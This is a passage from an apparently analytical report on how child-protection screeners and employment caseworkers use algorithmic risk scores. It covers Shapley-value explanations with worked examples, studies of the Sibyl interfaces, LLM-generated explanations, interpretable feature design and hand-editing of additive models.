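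The Wisconsin case lends some support to Allegheny's concern that workers would manipulate scores, since workers who know how an input affects the result may well change that input. But the incentives in Wisconsin were unusually strong because a child's placement could depend on the payment. Allegheny screeners control few of the inputs, such as the type of allegation. Withholding the whole model from workers seems excessive when only those few inputs need protecting.

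### A score as an argument

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) examines job placement in Denmark, where the national employment agency had introduced a model that predicts long-term unemployment among the newly unemployed. The researchers observed that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction and that its value was unclear to both caseworkers and jobseekers. This brief observation is the study's only finding about a real score.

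Most of the study concerns tools that caseworkers imagined. Between 35 and 40 caseworkers attended a workshop, and nine or ten of them had worked in job centres. Participants voted on how an algorithm might help with a fictional jobseeker who had arthritis and early signs of depression. Twenty of 21 voters would accept the algorithm's advice on whether to start the person on a gentle internship, and none would let it decide. Nine of 23 would let it decide whether to request medical records, and the rest would take its advice.

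The caseworkers liked the idea of advice partly because it would help them persuade other people. They could use a recommendation to convince a manager to pay for a medical report, or to show a jobseeker that a proposed internship had worked for others in the same position. Some also worried that they would lose their skills if they relied on the advice, as people do with satellite navigation.

Later interviews cast doubt on this enthusiasm. Requesting medical records had seemed almost routine at the workshop, but caseworkers explained that some jobseekers take the request as a sign of distrust, so the timing matters. Opinions about an imagined tool are weak evidence of how people will use a real one, and it may be relevant that the caseworkers thought of many uses for hypothetical advice but few for the score they already had.

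One team in Douglas County also worried about other people's reactions, fearing that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out "because of the score".

### What carries over between settings

The most consistent finding, in both child protection and employment services, is that workers understand the computed score poorly. Workers in both Colorado and Allegheny play guessing games with the score and complain about old history, although the two places use different models and procedures. Both behaviors probably arise wherever workers see a single number based on a family's past and have to judge a new event.

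Other habits depend on local arrangements. Colorado teams' indifference to middling scores makes sense because they have no rule for handling a 12, whereas Allegheny attaches a mandatory screen-in message to the highest scores. Workers can alter inputs only if they control them, and they need a reason to do so, so Wisconsin's experience may not be a good guide to Colorado. The Danish caseworkers' interest in persuading jobseekers has no equivalent in a screening meeting, because the family is not present.

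### Is it reasonable to ignore the score?

The score leaves out most of what the caller has just said, so workers are sometimes right to ignore it, as in the two training examples from Colorado. The score is more useful when the allegation is ambiguous, as with the child who had lacerations. In Douglas County, the predicted odds of removal at a score of 20 were more than ten times the odds at a score of 8, so a team that can't decide loses useful information if it ignores the score.

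The score is also only partly new information to a team. By the time the members open it, they have usually read the family's child welfare history, which accounts for much of the number. If they give the score full weight on top of their own impression, they count the same facts twice. The score can add a more consistent weighting of that history, along with information from benefits records that the team has not reviewed.

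A surprising score therefore deserves attention. If a family seems to have little history and the score is 15, the team may have missed something, or the software may have attached the wrong person's records. It would be sensible to look at the file again, as one of the teams in the Sibyl session did, whereas the worker who stuck with 8 learned nothing from the difference.

Workers in Douglas County also raised the problem of the missing allegation only when they disagreed with the score, although it is as good a reason to doubt a 2 that supports screening out as a 19 that opposes it. This looks like selective adherence. It may not be deliberate, since busy people naturally spend their time on results that surprise them, but it means that a score can reassure a team but will rarely correct its mistakes.

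Some workers also made a sound decision for a mistaken reason. In one case of suspected neglect, a worker argued that a score of 19 was too high because the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. Those facts may well have justified screening out the report, but they do not show that the score was wrong, because it did not rate that day's allegation. A team that understands this can screen out the report and still offer the family voluntary services, which it would have no reason to do if it dismissed the score as an error.

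## Interfaces that explain a score

A team in Douglas County guessed that "the alcohol" was behind a high score but could not check, because the screen did not explain the score. A list of the factors that had raised and lowered it would have let them do so. Alexandra Zytek, one of the designers of the Sibyl displays, told MIT News that it "can be a bit challenging" for workers to receive only a number from 1 to 20 and fit it into their work.

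Most interfaces that explain a score start from factor contributions, which are how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction for a particular child. Software has to calculate these for each child, because the model's weights are the same for every child and can't by themselves explain why one scored 19 and another scored 4. More than one way of calculating them is defensible.

### Dividing a prediction among its factors

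The usual method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payout among people who had earned it together. Applied to a computer model, it divides a prediction among the factors that produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier attempts to do this and introduced a version called SHAP. Sibyl also uses Shapley values.

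A factor's effect on a score can be hard to isolate because it can depend on which other factors the model has already been given. For example, an invented model uses two factors, the child's age and any earlier removal, to predict the chance of removal. With no information about the child, it predicts 5 percent. Given only that the child is a baby, it predicts 10 percent. Given only an earlier removal, it predicts 15 percent, and given both facts, it predicts 30 percent. When age comes first, it adds 5 percentage points and the earlier removal adds 20. When the earlier removal comes first, it adds 10 points and age adds 15. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so age gets 10 points and the earlier removal gets 15. Together they account for the whole rise from 5 to 30 percent.

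The same averaging works for any number of factors:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

- φⱼ is the contribution of factor j.
- M is the total number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of factors in it. S can be empty.
- v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only the factors in S.
- S ∪ {j} is the same set with factor j added, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins.
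- The exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.
- Σ is the sum over every possible set S.

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With two factors it is always one half, as in the invented model. For three factors, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the full sum in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, with weights of one third, one sixth, one sixth and one third.

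Shapley values appeal to designers because the factors' contributions, added to the model's average prediction, exactly equal the prediction for the case. A factor that never changes the prediction has a contribution of zero, and two factors that always make the same difference have equal contributions. Aas and colleagues note that only Shapley values have these three properties and a fourth, which concerns how the contributions behave when two models are combined.

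The drawback is the amount of calculation, since each extra factor doubles the number of sets. Ten factors have 1,024 sets, and the 460 candidate factors for Douglas County's model would have a 139-digit number of sets. Programs therefore sample some of the sets, or use a shortcut if the model is simple enough.

### A worked example

Colorado's model is simple enough for a shortcut, because it multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. If the factors are also statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no clue to the value of another, Aas and colleagues show that the long formula shrinks to

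contribution of factor j = βⱼ × (xⱼ − aⱼ)

where βⱼ is the factor's weight (or coefficient), xⱼ is its value for this child and aⱼ is its average value. The baseline is the model's constant plus every weight times its average, which is the total for a child who is average in every respect. The matching formula in Lundberg and Lee gives the constant alone as the baseline. That only adds up if the weighted averages happen to cancel out, so a designer should use the longer version.

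In a logistic regression, the contributions add up to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The computer then converts this total to a probability.

Here is an invented example with three factors and a baseline log-odds of −2.5, which corresponds to a 7.6 percent chance of removal.

| Factor | Weight | This child | Average | Contribution |
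|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | +1.2 |
| Months on public benefits in the past two years | 0.05 | 16 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Age in years | −0.1 | 11 | 7 | −0.4 |

The total is −2.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −1.2, which corresponds to 23.1 percent. The earlier reports matter most, and the child's age partly offsets them.

A screener would want to know how many percentage points each factor added, but this simple sum can't show that, because the amount depends on the order in which the factors are added. The benefits factor adds a little over four points if it comes first (from 7.6 to 11.9 percent) but almost ten if it comes after the earlier reports (from 21.4 to 31 percent). A designer who wants to show percentage points has to go back to averaging over all the orders. Bars without units, like Sibyl's, avoid the problem but show the worker only which factors matter more.

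### Why a contribution is not a cause

A factor's contribution describes how the model calculated its score. In the invented example, the months on benefits raised the prediction, but cutting off the family's benefits would not make the child safer. Long periods on benefits may be associated with removal because poor families are under more strain, or because they have contact with more officials who are required to report. The model would give the factor the same weight in either case.

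The screeners who worked on Sibyl had asked what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. Zytek and colleagues point out that the model has not learned causal relationships, so no explanation of it can provide this information.

Contributions are also comparisons with an average, which is easy to forget when the display shows only a coloured bar. If the child in the example had one earlier report instead of five, that factor would contribute −0.4, because the average is two. Sibyl would list it as a protective factor, even though a report of maltreatment does not protect a child. The average comes from children whom someone has already reported, so a "low" number of reports may still be high for the neighbourhood. According to Aas and colleagues, LIME, another popular technique, compares a person with similar people, so its numbers mean something different from SHAP's.

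One screener noticed that two missing dates of birth appeared as a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". A missing date probably lowers a score because the software can't find a person's records without it, as in Douglas County. If so, the bar accurately showed how the model produced the score but gave a misleading picture of the family. Only a screener who knew how the records were linked could have taken it as a warning that the score was too low.

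The independence assumption causes another problem. Suppose the model has kept the number of reports in the past 24 months and dropped the number in the past 12. To calculate v(S), the software must fill in values for the factors outside S. If it draws them at random from other children's records, the 12-month count gets a contribution of zero, because the model doesn't use it. If it draws them from children who share the known values, the 12-month count gets part of the credit, because a child with many reports in the last year must also have many in the last two.

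Both answers can be useful, since the zero describes the model's arithmetic and the shared credit describes what the 12-month count implies about the likely prediction. Aas and colleagues prefer the second approach and warn that explanations assuming independence can be very wrong even for a linear model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that Shapley values are unique only after someone has defined v(S). For a screener who wants to know whether "the alcohol" raised the score, the model's arithmetic seems the better answer, but workers can't see on the screen which approach the designer chose.

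### Sibyl's five interfaces

Zytek and colleagues worked for about a year with 19 screeners in Larimer County, Colorado. After the simulated session in which the teams distrusted or ignored surprising scores, the researchers asked the same screeners in interviews what else they wanted to see. The screeners were sure they wanted to know why the model made its predictions, and thought it would help to see how important each factor was. The researchers then mocked up five interfaces and asked for comments.

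The case-specific details view is a table of factors with a bar showing how much each one contributes. Red bars point right for factors that raise the risk, and blue bars point left for factors that lower it. The designers expected this view to help with all four difficulties from the session: distrust, disagreement with the score, confusion about the prediction target, and the fear that colleagues would stop thinking. For example, a screener who found a score too high could see whether it came from something the team had missed or from something the team knew to be out of date. The designers also added a layout that lists risk and protective factors side by side, as screeners were used to doing.

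The main objection to this view was its length, although there were also complaints about how the factors were worded and grouped. The first version listed more than 400 factors, many with a weight of zero or close to it, and one screener asked to see only the "material" ones. The designers cut the default list to the ten largest contributions and added a button to show the rest. These ten bars don't add up to the full prediction, so a row for everything else would be a sensible addition.

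Sibyl's sandbox lets the user change up to four factors and see the new score. It also lists what the score would be if each yes-or-no factor were reversed. The designers hoped screeners would use it to settle disagreements. For example, a worker who believed a score was high only because of a father's old court case could remove the case and check. Screeners worried that colleagues would read the results as advice about what to change in a family, or as showing cause and effect. They thought the sandbox would be more useful to supervisors who review decisions afterwards.

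The sandbox also made it easy to enter combinations of factors that no child could have. The model had both the child's age and separate factors for age bands, and one participant was unsure whether changing one would update the other. A user who changed the age from zero to six could leave "less than 1 year old" switched on, which would make the score meaningless.

The similar cases view finds past cases with similar factor values and shows their histories on a shared timeline, with each report, investigation and removal marked. It was meant to build trust by showing how earlier cases had turned out, and to encourage a closer look at the details of a case. Some screeners had asked for something like it, while others thought it would be too much to absorb in a few minutes. When they saw the mock-up, screeners raised more serious objections, because their training discourages them from deciding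 a case by its resemblance to another. Doing so can entrench bias, since a team may expect removal, and help to bring it about, if similar children were usually removed.

The mock-up also had a technical weakness, because it weighted every factor equally when searching for similar cases, while the model gives many factors no weight. Two children could therefore look alike on the timeline but have very different scores. The researchers dropped this view from their later study, though county officials thought it could help them investigate unusual predictions afterward.

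The last two views describe the model in general. One ranks all the factors by overall importance and briefly explains how the model works and how accurate it is. A factor's importance is how much worse the predictions become when its values are shuffled among the cases. The other view, factor distributions, lets the user pick a score and shows the typical factor values of past children with that score and the percentage of them who were removed. Both views were meant to build trust and clarify what the model predicts. Screeners found the importance ranking intuitive, but said both views held too much information for a meeting and would suit training better. They also thought the distributions could reveal gaps in the services families receive.

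### What screeners found helpful

Zytek and colleagues then ran two user studies of the four remaining views. The first was mainly meant to find faults in the design and involved 12 data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience. The second involved 13 of the county's screeners. Each participant watched a short video about the tool and received seven real case reports with the names changed. For each case, they explored the interfaces, decided whether to screen the report in, and answered questions. Not everyone finished all seven cases. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the non-experts completed 75.

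| View | Screeners who found it helpful (% of analyses) | Non-experts who found it helpful (% of analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Factor distributions | 20.5 | 8.0 |
| Sandbox | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Overall factor importance | 0 | 0 |

The contributions view's lead is too large to be due to chance, but that view had the advantage of being shown first in every case. The designers had made it the default because screeners preferred it in the interviews. A busy person who finds enough on the first page has little reason to open the others, and the researchers suggest this when they note that screeners are used to deciding quickly. They add that the sandbox is useful only to someone with a specific what-if question, and that the general views may help more before screening starts.

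The screeners also explained what made them trust the model more or less. The most common single reason for trusting it, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with their own intuition. Another 21 answers cited something in the details view, such as the particular factors it listed or how few risk factors there were. Reasons for distrust included the model missing a key fact, for example that the matter was one for the police, and giving a factor the wrong weight. One screener wrote that young children left alone are "still cause for concern" whatever the family's past involvement.

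That screener's comment shows that the details view worked as intended, because it let the worker identify a specific disagreement. But the screeners rarely used explanations to find errors in the model. When they thought a score was wrong, they tended to discount the model altogether. They showed almost no interest in how it worked and wanted information about the case instead. The details view can provide some of that, since a list of the largest contributions is also a short summary of the family's history. This may explain the view's popularity better than an interest in understanding the model does.

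The studies have serious limits. To protect privacy, the researchers paired real case descriptions with synthetic factor data, generated by computer to resemble real records, so the factors on the screen did not belong to the family in the description. In two answers, screeners complained of confusing information, and one of those answers mentioned discrepancies between the report and the tool. The study design may have caused this confusion, rather than a fault in Sibyl.

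Helpfulness was also self-reported, and nobody measured whether the decisions were any good. With invented factors and no real outcomes, nobody could have. The 73 analyses came from only 13 people, and no group worked with the score alone for comparison. The figures are good evidence of which view screeners preferred, and they leave open whether that view improves screening. (A later section takes up measured effects on decisions.)

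One non-expert relied on the score to justify screening out a report and admitted to not having looked closely at all the factors, which is a reason for caution. Non-experts reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for screeners. Newly hired screeners may resemble the non-experts more than the researchers' experienced collaborators did.

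### What workers in Allegheny County asked for

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) took a broader approach, presenting ten ideas for new interfaces to 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. The participants discussed the ideas during working hours on two visits. Seven of the ideas had sketches, none had a working prototype, and no participant saw all ten.

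Workers were most enthusiastic about controlling the score's inputs. The idea came from a call screener who wanted to remove items from a score and "kinda play with it". All eight people who discussed it expected it to help. They wanted to remove dead relatives and people no longer involved in the child's life, and to exclude a parent's distant past.

This is nearly the same function as Sibyl's sandbox, which Colorado's screeners found helpful in only 16.4 percent of analyses. Part of the difference in reception must come from how the tools were evaluated, because people judge a sketch more generously than a page they have to use during a case. The tools also had different purposes. Sibyl's designers meant the sandbox for exploring the model, while Allegheny's workers hoped to correct the score with facts they knew and pass the corrected version on.

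The model was trained on records that included the dead relatives and the old convictions, so a score corrected to exclude them may no longer match the removal rate printed next to it. Two workers worried that they might not know enough, or might introduce their own bias. The participants proposed safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and having the worker record the reason for each change. Kawakami and colleagues concede that building and validating such a tool would be a major technical task.

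Another sketch showed the factors behind a score next to relevant facts that the model could not use. Six of the eight workers who saw it found it helpful. One supervisor said that if the main factors had little to do with the case, she would have better grounds for an override. A call screener wanted the display to highlight only the unusual factors that had pushed the score up. That would improve on a plain top-ten list, since a team that has just read the family's history doesn't need to see most of it again.

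Workers also wanted to read the records behind a factor. One call screener, shown the example of a mother's fourth referral, immediately asked what was in the report, since all four referrals could concern the same incident. The factor's contribution to the score can't show this because the model only has the number of referrals. A link from the factor to the original reports would let workers check, if they have time to follow it.

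The sketch of similar past cases divided people here too. Six of nine thought it at least somewhat useful, two did not, and one was unsure. Supporters thought it could make decisions more consistent between workers or give workers facts to back up a recommendation. A supervisor who rejected the idea said, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." That objection also applies to the score, since every score is based on what happened to other families, though the timeline of similar cases makes this easier to see.

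Kawakami and colleagues asked workers about things they hadn't used, a common weakness in such studies, and did not measure their decisions. The workers also all came from one office with one tool, and many were frustrated with it, which may have made any change look attractive.

### Showing uncertainty and gaps

When the model gives a child a 48 percent chance of removal, that figure expresses uncertainty about whether the child will be removed. The figure itself may also be unreliable, for instance because the records are incomplete or the model was trained on few families like this one.

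Kawakami and colleagues tested a standard way of showing uncertainty, a bell-shaped curve over the range of possible scores. Most participants found it unhelpful. Two would have ignored the curve and read off the peak, and another expected to be more confused. Some workers supported the idea because they thought a wide curve might prompt them to review the file again, or help them decide how much weight to give the score in a borderline case.

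The workers responded better to a sketch that flagged unusual cases. The software counted how many past cases closely resembled the current one and listed reasons the case might be unusual, such as a report that named no perpetrator. One call screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses who had been treated in another county. The model had no record of the treatment, the score was low, and the office eventually had to screen the report in anyway. A warning would have been valuable in that case, but one supervisor pointed out that she can already see when a report names no perpetrator.

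Her objection suggests that any warning should give the worker new information. The worker already has the text of the report, but often doesn't know the state of the data behind the score. A Colorado team can't tell from the screen whether the software found a stepfather's history or failed to match him. Neither study tried a line such as "no records found for one adult in this household," which would take a second to read and let the team know that a 4 might be too low.

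The trial county's model never includes the current allegation, so the interface could show a fixed sentence about this next to every score, without any calculation. Workers may stop noticing a sentence that never changes. Still, teams in Douglas County mentioned missing information mainly when they disagreed with a score, and the sentence might prompt them to question scores they agree with too.

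### Turning contributions into sentences

A language model can turn a chart of contributions into prose for people who find the chart hard to read. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) calculates SHAP contributions in the ordinary way, then passes the largest ones to a language model with a note on what the figures mean. The language model then writes a short explanation. In a house-price example, the explanation is that 2,090 square feet of living space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price. The language model has no part in the prediction, so any mistakes it makes are limited to the explanation.

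A second language model grades each explanation for accuracy, completeness and style, and a word count determines the length grade. If the grade is too low, the system can show the chart instead. To test the accuracy grades, the researchers compared them with human judgments of 50 explanations, some of which contained deliberate errors. The grader agreed with the human judgments on 96 percent of the explanations, but it accepted one of the 16 inaccurate ones. An agency that relied on the grader as a safeguard would need to test it on far more cases.

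The researchers used GPT-4o for both jobs and produced 2,197 explanations of predictions about house prices, exam results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. Without sample texts to imitate, the system got full marks for accuracy under two of the three instructions they tried, but its explanations were long-winded. Adding samples improved the style but introduced some errors. The best overall balance came from using one handwritten sample and three that the system had generated and checked, which gave an average accuracy score of 3.8 out of 4.

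One set of PDF explanations scored zero for accuracy because it used comparisons such as "larger". The grader received each file's size but not the typical size, so it could not verify these comparisons, and the writer had no basis for making them. Newer, much stronger language models would have the same trouble with the same inputs.

An explanation of a child's score would constantly need comparisons with averages. In the worked example, the contribution of +1.2 from five earlier reports makes sense only because the average is two. An agency would therefore have to supply the averages along with the contributions, which Zytek and colleagues propose as a next step.

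Their other proposal, that future explanations could supply a reason for a pattern, is more troubling. An explanation might say, for example, that old houses sell for more because they were built with better materials. This speculation is harmless for a house buyer. In child protection, however, a screener might be given a reason why benefit payments signal danger to a child, when the model contains no such reason. The explanation would present an association as a cause, and the screener would have no way to tell which part came from the data.

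Explingo's evaluation involved no users, but *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) tested explanations of this kind on people. More than 90 percent of a surveyed general audience found the stories convincing. In a credit-scoring task, people also answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly with the stories than with only the SHAP values. The comprehension result is encouraging, but the 90 percent figure matters less because a convincing explanation of a wrong score is more harmful than an unconvincing one. A general audience judging credit decisions is also very different from a screening team.

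In Colorado, explaining the score in sentences has one practical advantage over using a table of coloured bars. A team of five has already listened to someone read out the report, and a supervisor could also read out two sentences about the score. A table works less well for people at the far end of the room.

### Fitting the view to the moment

Screeners have one or two minutes of discussion before they decide, so a view belongs in the meeting only if it can change the discussion within that time. A short list of contributions can do this by showing the team that a 19 comes mostly from reports about a parent who has moved out, or that a surprising 15 comes from a placement nobody had mentioned. The list should show the average next to the child's own value, along with the percentage of children at that score who were removed and any warning about missing records. Zytek and colleagues caution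 that people give too much weight to whatever is most memorable, so a list that starts with protective factors may lead to different decisions from one that starts with risks. The side-by-side layout reduces this problem.

Overall importance and factor distributions belong in training, where a wrong first impression has no consequences for a family. This helps only if workers attend, and some in Douglas County had not read their existing training materials. Workers already play a game of guessing a child's score, and a trainer might do better to build on that. A team could guess what share of children with a score of 12 were later removed from their homes, then look up the answer in the distributions view.

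The sandbox and similar cases suit supervision, because a supervisor reviewing an override has time to ask whether the score would still have been high without the father's record, and has the case file to check the answer. Allegheny's workers also discussed private feedback on how their past decisions had turned out, and four of six thought it would be useful. But two workers feared that managers would use it against them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it. Workers could have the same fear about any tool for reviewing past decisions.

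All of this evidence comes from child protection, and the best time to use each view may differ in other fields. An employment counsellor would have time to use a sandbox during an interview, but using it there would also be riskier because the jobseeker is in the room and will want to know what to change. The sandbox would seem to show this, but it can only show how the score would change.

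## Building workers' knowledge into the tool

The call screener in Allegheny County who wanted to remove dead relatives from a score knew a fact that was missing from the model. Agencies can use such knowledge by having workers help word and group the factors on the screen, which makes a score easier to question but doesn't change it. Workers can also help decide what the model predicts and how much each factor counts, or supply facts about a case that no database holds. Changes to the model or its inputs are riskier than changes to the display, because one mistaken belief could alter the scores of many families.

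### Wording and grouping the factors

Developers usually have to rewrite information before a model can use it. A regression can't process the word "female", so they create a factor called "gender is female" and set it to true or false. The first version of Sibyl showed factors in that form, so a screener might have to work out what "role of child is sibling: false" meant. One participant in the user studies found the true and false labels hard to interpret and suggested plain statements such as "no perpetrator named". Zytek and colleagues then rewrote the labels so that every line is a true statement about the child, for example "child does not have siblings".

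The child's age caused a different problem. The model had a number for age and a separate true-or-false factor for each age band, so the same fact took up several lines that could seem to contradict each other. Here is an invented example for a baby.

| Line on the screen | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Age of child: 0 | −0.1 |
| Child is less than 1 year old: true | +0.6 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 years old: false | +0.05 |

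A screener would read that being a baby slightly lowers the risk, raises it a lot, and raises it a little more. The designers fixed this by merging such factors and adding up their contributions. In this example, the screen would show a single line, "infant, +0.55".

The designers could add up the contributions of the three age factors because contributions are designed to be summed. The sum is also more trustworthy than the separate contributions, because a method that treats the three factors as independent compares the baby with children who can't exist, such as a newborn who is also between one and three. In a linear model like Colorado's, the sum equals what age would have contributed if the designers had treated it as one factor from the start.

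Merging also helped shorten the list of more than 400 factors. But neither merging nor rewording could fix the blue bar that made two missing birth dates look protective. The bar's label was already plain and true, and Zytek and colleagues don't report a fix.

### What makes a factor useful to a worker

Some of Sibyl's designers later turned these complaints into more general guidance. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 machine learning papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition. They propose a taxonomy based on their projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. Its main properties are listed below, with some examples from the paper and some invented ones.

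| Property | What it means | Example in child protection |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the prediction target | Earlier removals |
| Model-ready | It is in the final form that the model uses | "Gender is female: true" |
| Readable | It uses words or codes that workers know | "Mother is missing date of birth" instead of "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | It is phrased as workers would say it | "The child has no siblings" |
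| Understandable | It refers to something real that workers can reason about | Age in years, but not the logarithm of age |
| Meaningful | Workers have reason to believe it is related to the target | An earlier removal, but not a missing birth date |
| Abstract concept | It combines several factors into an idea from the field | "Stability", from house moves and changes of carer |
| Trackable | Workers can find the records behind it | Number of earlier reports, with a link to each |
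| Simulatable | Workers could recalculate it themselves | "Reports in the past 12 months", but not "report trend" |

Designers can add several of these properties without changing the model. They can convert scaled numbers back to their original values, or mark values that the software filled in because the real ones were missing. They can also group ages by developmental stage, such as infant, toddler and teenager, instead of by equal spans of years. Screeners in the child welfare project often referred to age categories like these.

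Zytek and colleagues conclude that screeners need factors that are meaningful, understandable and human-worded, because screeners trust their own way of deciding and mainly want the model to highlight what they may have missed. The researchers leave trackability off this list, though they found it important for security analysts, who had to inspect the original computer logs. The Allegheny screener who wanted to know what was in a mother's four referrals seems to have needed trackability just as much.

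A display that suits workers can also describe the model less accurately. The true-or-false labels were awkward, but they described the model's logic most faithfully. Rewording them loses almost no information, but combining several factors into one can hide a lot. For example, the taxonomy's designers suggest adding up reports of physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. That would save space, but a team that has just heard an allegation of sexual abuse will want to know whether an earlier report alleged the same thing. The designers also warn that a dishonest developer could hide the effect of race by including it in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors".

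Hiding a factor that workers find irrelevant can also mislead them. Some screeners didn't see what food aid had to do with a child's removal from home. If a designer responded by dropping food aid from the display, it would still affect the scores, and screeners would look for the reason elsewhere. To avoid this, the designer could keep showing the factor or remove it from the model and retrain.

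Retraining a model on interpretable factors may reduce its performance very little. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, quotes Zytek as saying that her team retrained the child welfare model using only factors that met the team's definitions of interpretability, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible". She gave no figure, so a county that retrains its model this way should measure the loss on its own records.

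### Choosing the target and the factors

Rewording does not help if the model predicts the wrong thing. Zytek and colleagues listed the difficulties that people have with computed predictions, and their only remedy for an unhelpful target was to retrain the model with a new target. Frontline workers could help choose the target by explaining what they would do with the prediction. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, caseworkers in several places said that knowing a family's long-term risk did not help them deal with unstable housing or poor access to medical care. Long-term risk may well be useful to a hotline team, which has a different job. The Wisconsin agency avoided choosing a target, because its own tool, 7ei, makes no prediction.

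Experts also decide which factors the model may use. Grimon and Mills report that the model in the trial county left out race, ethnicity and disability. Leaving out a factor is often a moral decision. For example, a county may think it wrong to raise a family's score because of a disability, even if disability helps predict removal.

Excluding a factor can reduce accuracy only slightly when factors overlap, as with the "ever" factors that the ACLU's auditors removed from Allegheny's model. But if the remaining factors contain most of the same information, the exclusion will also change the scores very little.

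### Editing the model by hand

Experts can also leave a factor in the model and change how it counts. This is easiest in an additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₖ are the factors, and f₁ is the curve that converts the first factor into a contribution. In Colorado's model, every curve is a straight line. A bent curve for age could make the predicted risk high for babies, low for eight-year-olds and high again for teenagers. An expert can inspect each curve and redraw part of it without changing the others.

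*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for building workers' knowledge into a model. Its motivating example comes from hospital data, where models predicted that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Researchers suspect that asthmatic patients did better because they received care earlier. If so, a hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might deny these patients the early care that had lowered their risk. A child protection model could similarly rate the most troubled families as low risk if intensive help had kept their children at home.

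A physician on the research team used the tool to edit a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based on data from 26,564 child patients at a large hospital. The model predicted whether the hospital had treated a child for sepsis. Like removal from home, treatment is an action and only an indirect sign of danger.

The curve for body temperature peaked at about 96°F. There was no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that children with fevers in that range would not look healthier than they were.

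People who know the field can also justify a pattern that looks wrong. The risk linked to breathing rate was lowest about five breaths a minute below the official normal value. The researchers accepted this pattern because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official range suggests.

For temperatures between 104 and 105.5°F, the physician required that the predicted risk never fall as the temperature rises. GAM Changer applies this rule with isotonic regression, which finds the smallest changes that keep the curve from falling. A child protection agency might want the same rule for the number of earlier reports. In this invented example, the rule changes only the values for two and three reports.

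| Earlier reports | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the data | 900 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Contribution before | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Contribution after | −0.4 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.9 |

The original contribution drops from 0.5 at two reports to 0.3 at three, which breaks the rule. The method replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of children: (300 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.45.

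In a linear model, the same rule means only that the factor's weight can't be negative. But the sign of one weight can be misleading when factors overlap. Suppose the weight is +0.5 for each report in the past 24 months and −0.2 for each report in the past 12. A report from last month belongs to both counts, so it adds 0.3 despite the negative weight, while a report from 18 months ago adds 0.5. The expert should therefore ask whether older reports can really matter more than recent ones.

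The effect of such an edit on accuracy depends on where the pattern came from. If the dip at three reports was a fluke, removing it does no harm and may improve predictions for new families. But perhaps the third report usually led to an offer of help, and the help worked. Removing the dip would then make the model less accurate on past records, but the edit could still be right because the team is deciding about a family that hasn't had the help yet. A fall in measured accuracy is therefore a reason to find out why the pattern existed before rejecting the change.

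GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a chosen group such as women. It also shows which groups an edit affects most. For example, changing the curve for elderly patients would affect more women than men because women live longer. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons. These safeguards are sensible, but the physicians who edited the medical models belonged to the research team, and the formal evaluation involved seven data scientists. A group of screeners would probably need an analyst to help them use the tool.

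### Scores that workers can add up themselves

Developers build a points-based score by choosing a few factors and rounding their weights to whole numbers, which makes it simple enough to calculate without a computer. The invented three-factor model described earlier had weights of 0.4 for each earlier report, 0.05 for each month on benefits and −0.1 for each year of age. If one point stands for 0.2, each report adds two points, every four months on benefits add one, and every two full years of age subtract one. The child in that example, aged 11 with five earlier reports and 16 months on benefits, gets 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 points. Nine points correspond to a 25 percent chance of removal, compared with 23.1 percent in the original model.

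A team could check that sum in seconds and argue about whether a report deserves two points. The format would be familiar, because the manual questionnaires that most American agencies still use also have preset weights. Rounding lowered performance by about two percentage points in this case, and dropping factors could lower it more. But most of the predictive power of the trial county's model came from the household's past involvement with child protection, so a short score based on that history might predict fairly well.

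The drawback of a points-based score is that workers who can calculate it can also work out how to change it. Caseworkers in Wisconsin did this with a 104-item form, and a five-item form would be easier. Points therefore work better for factors from existing records than for those the worker fills in.

### Asking workers for what the records lack

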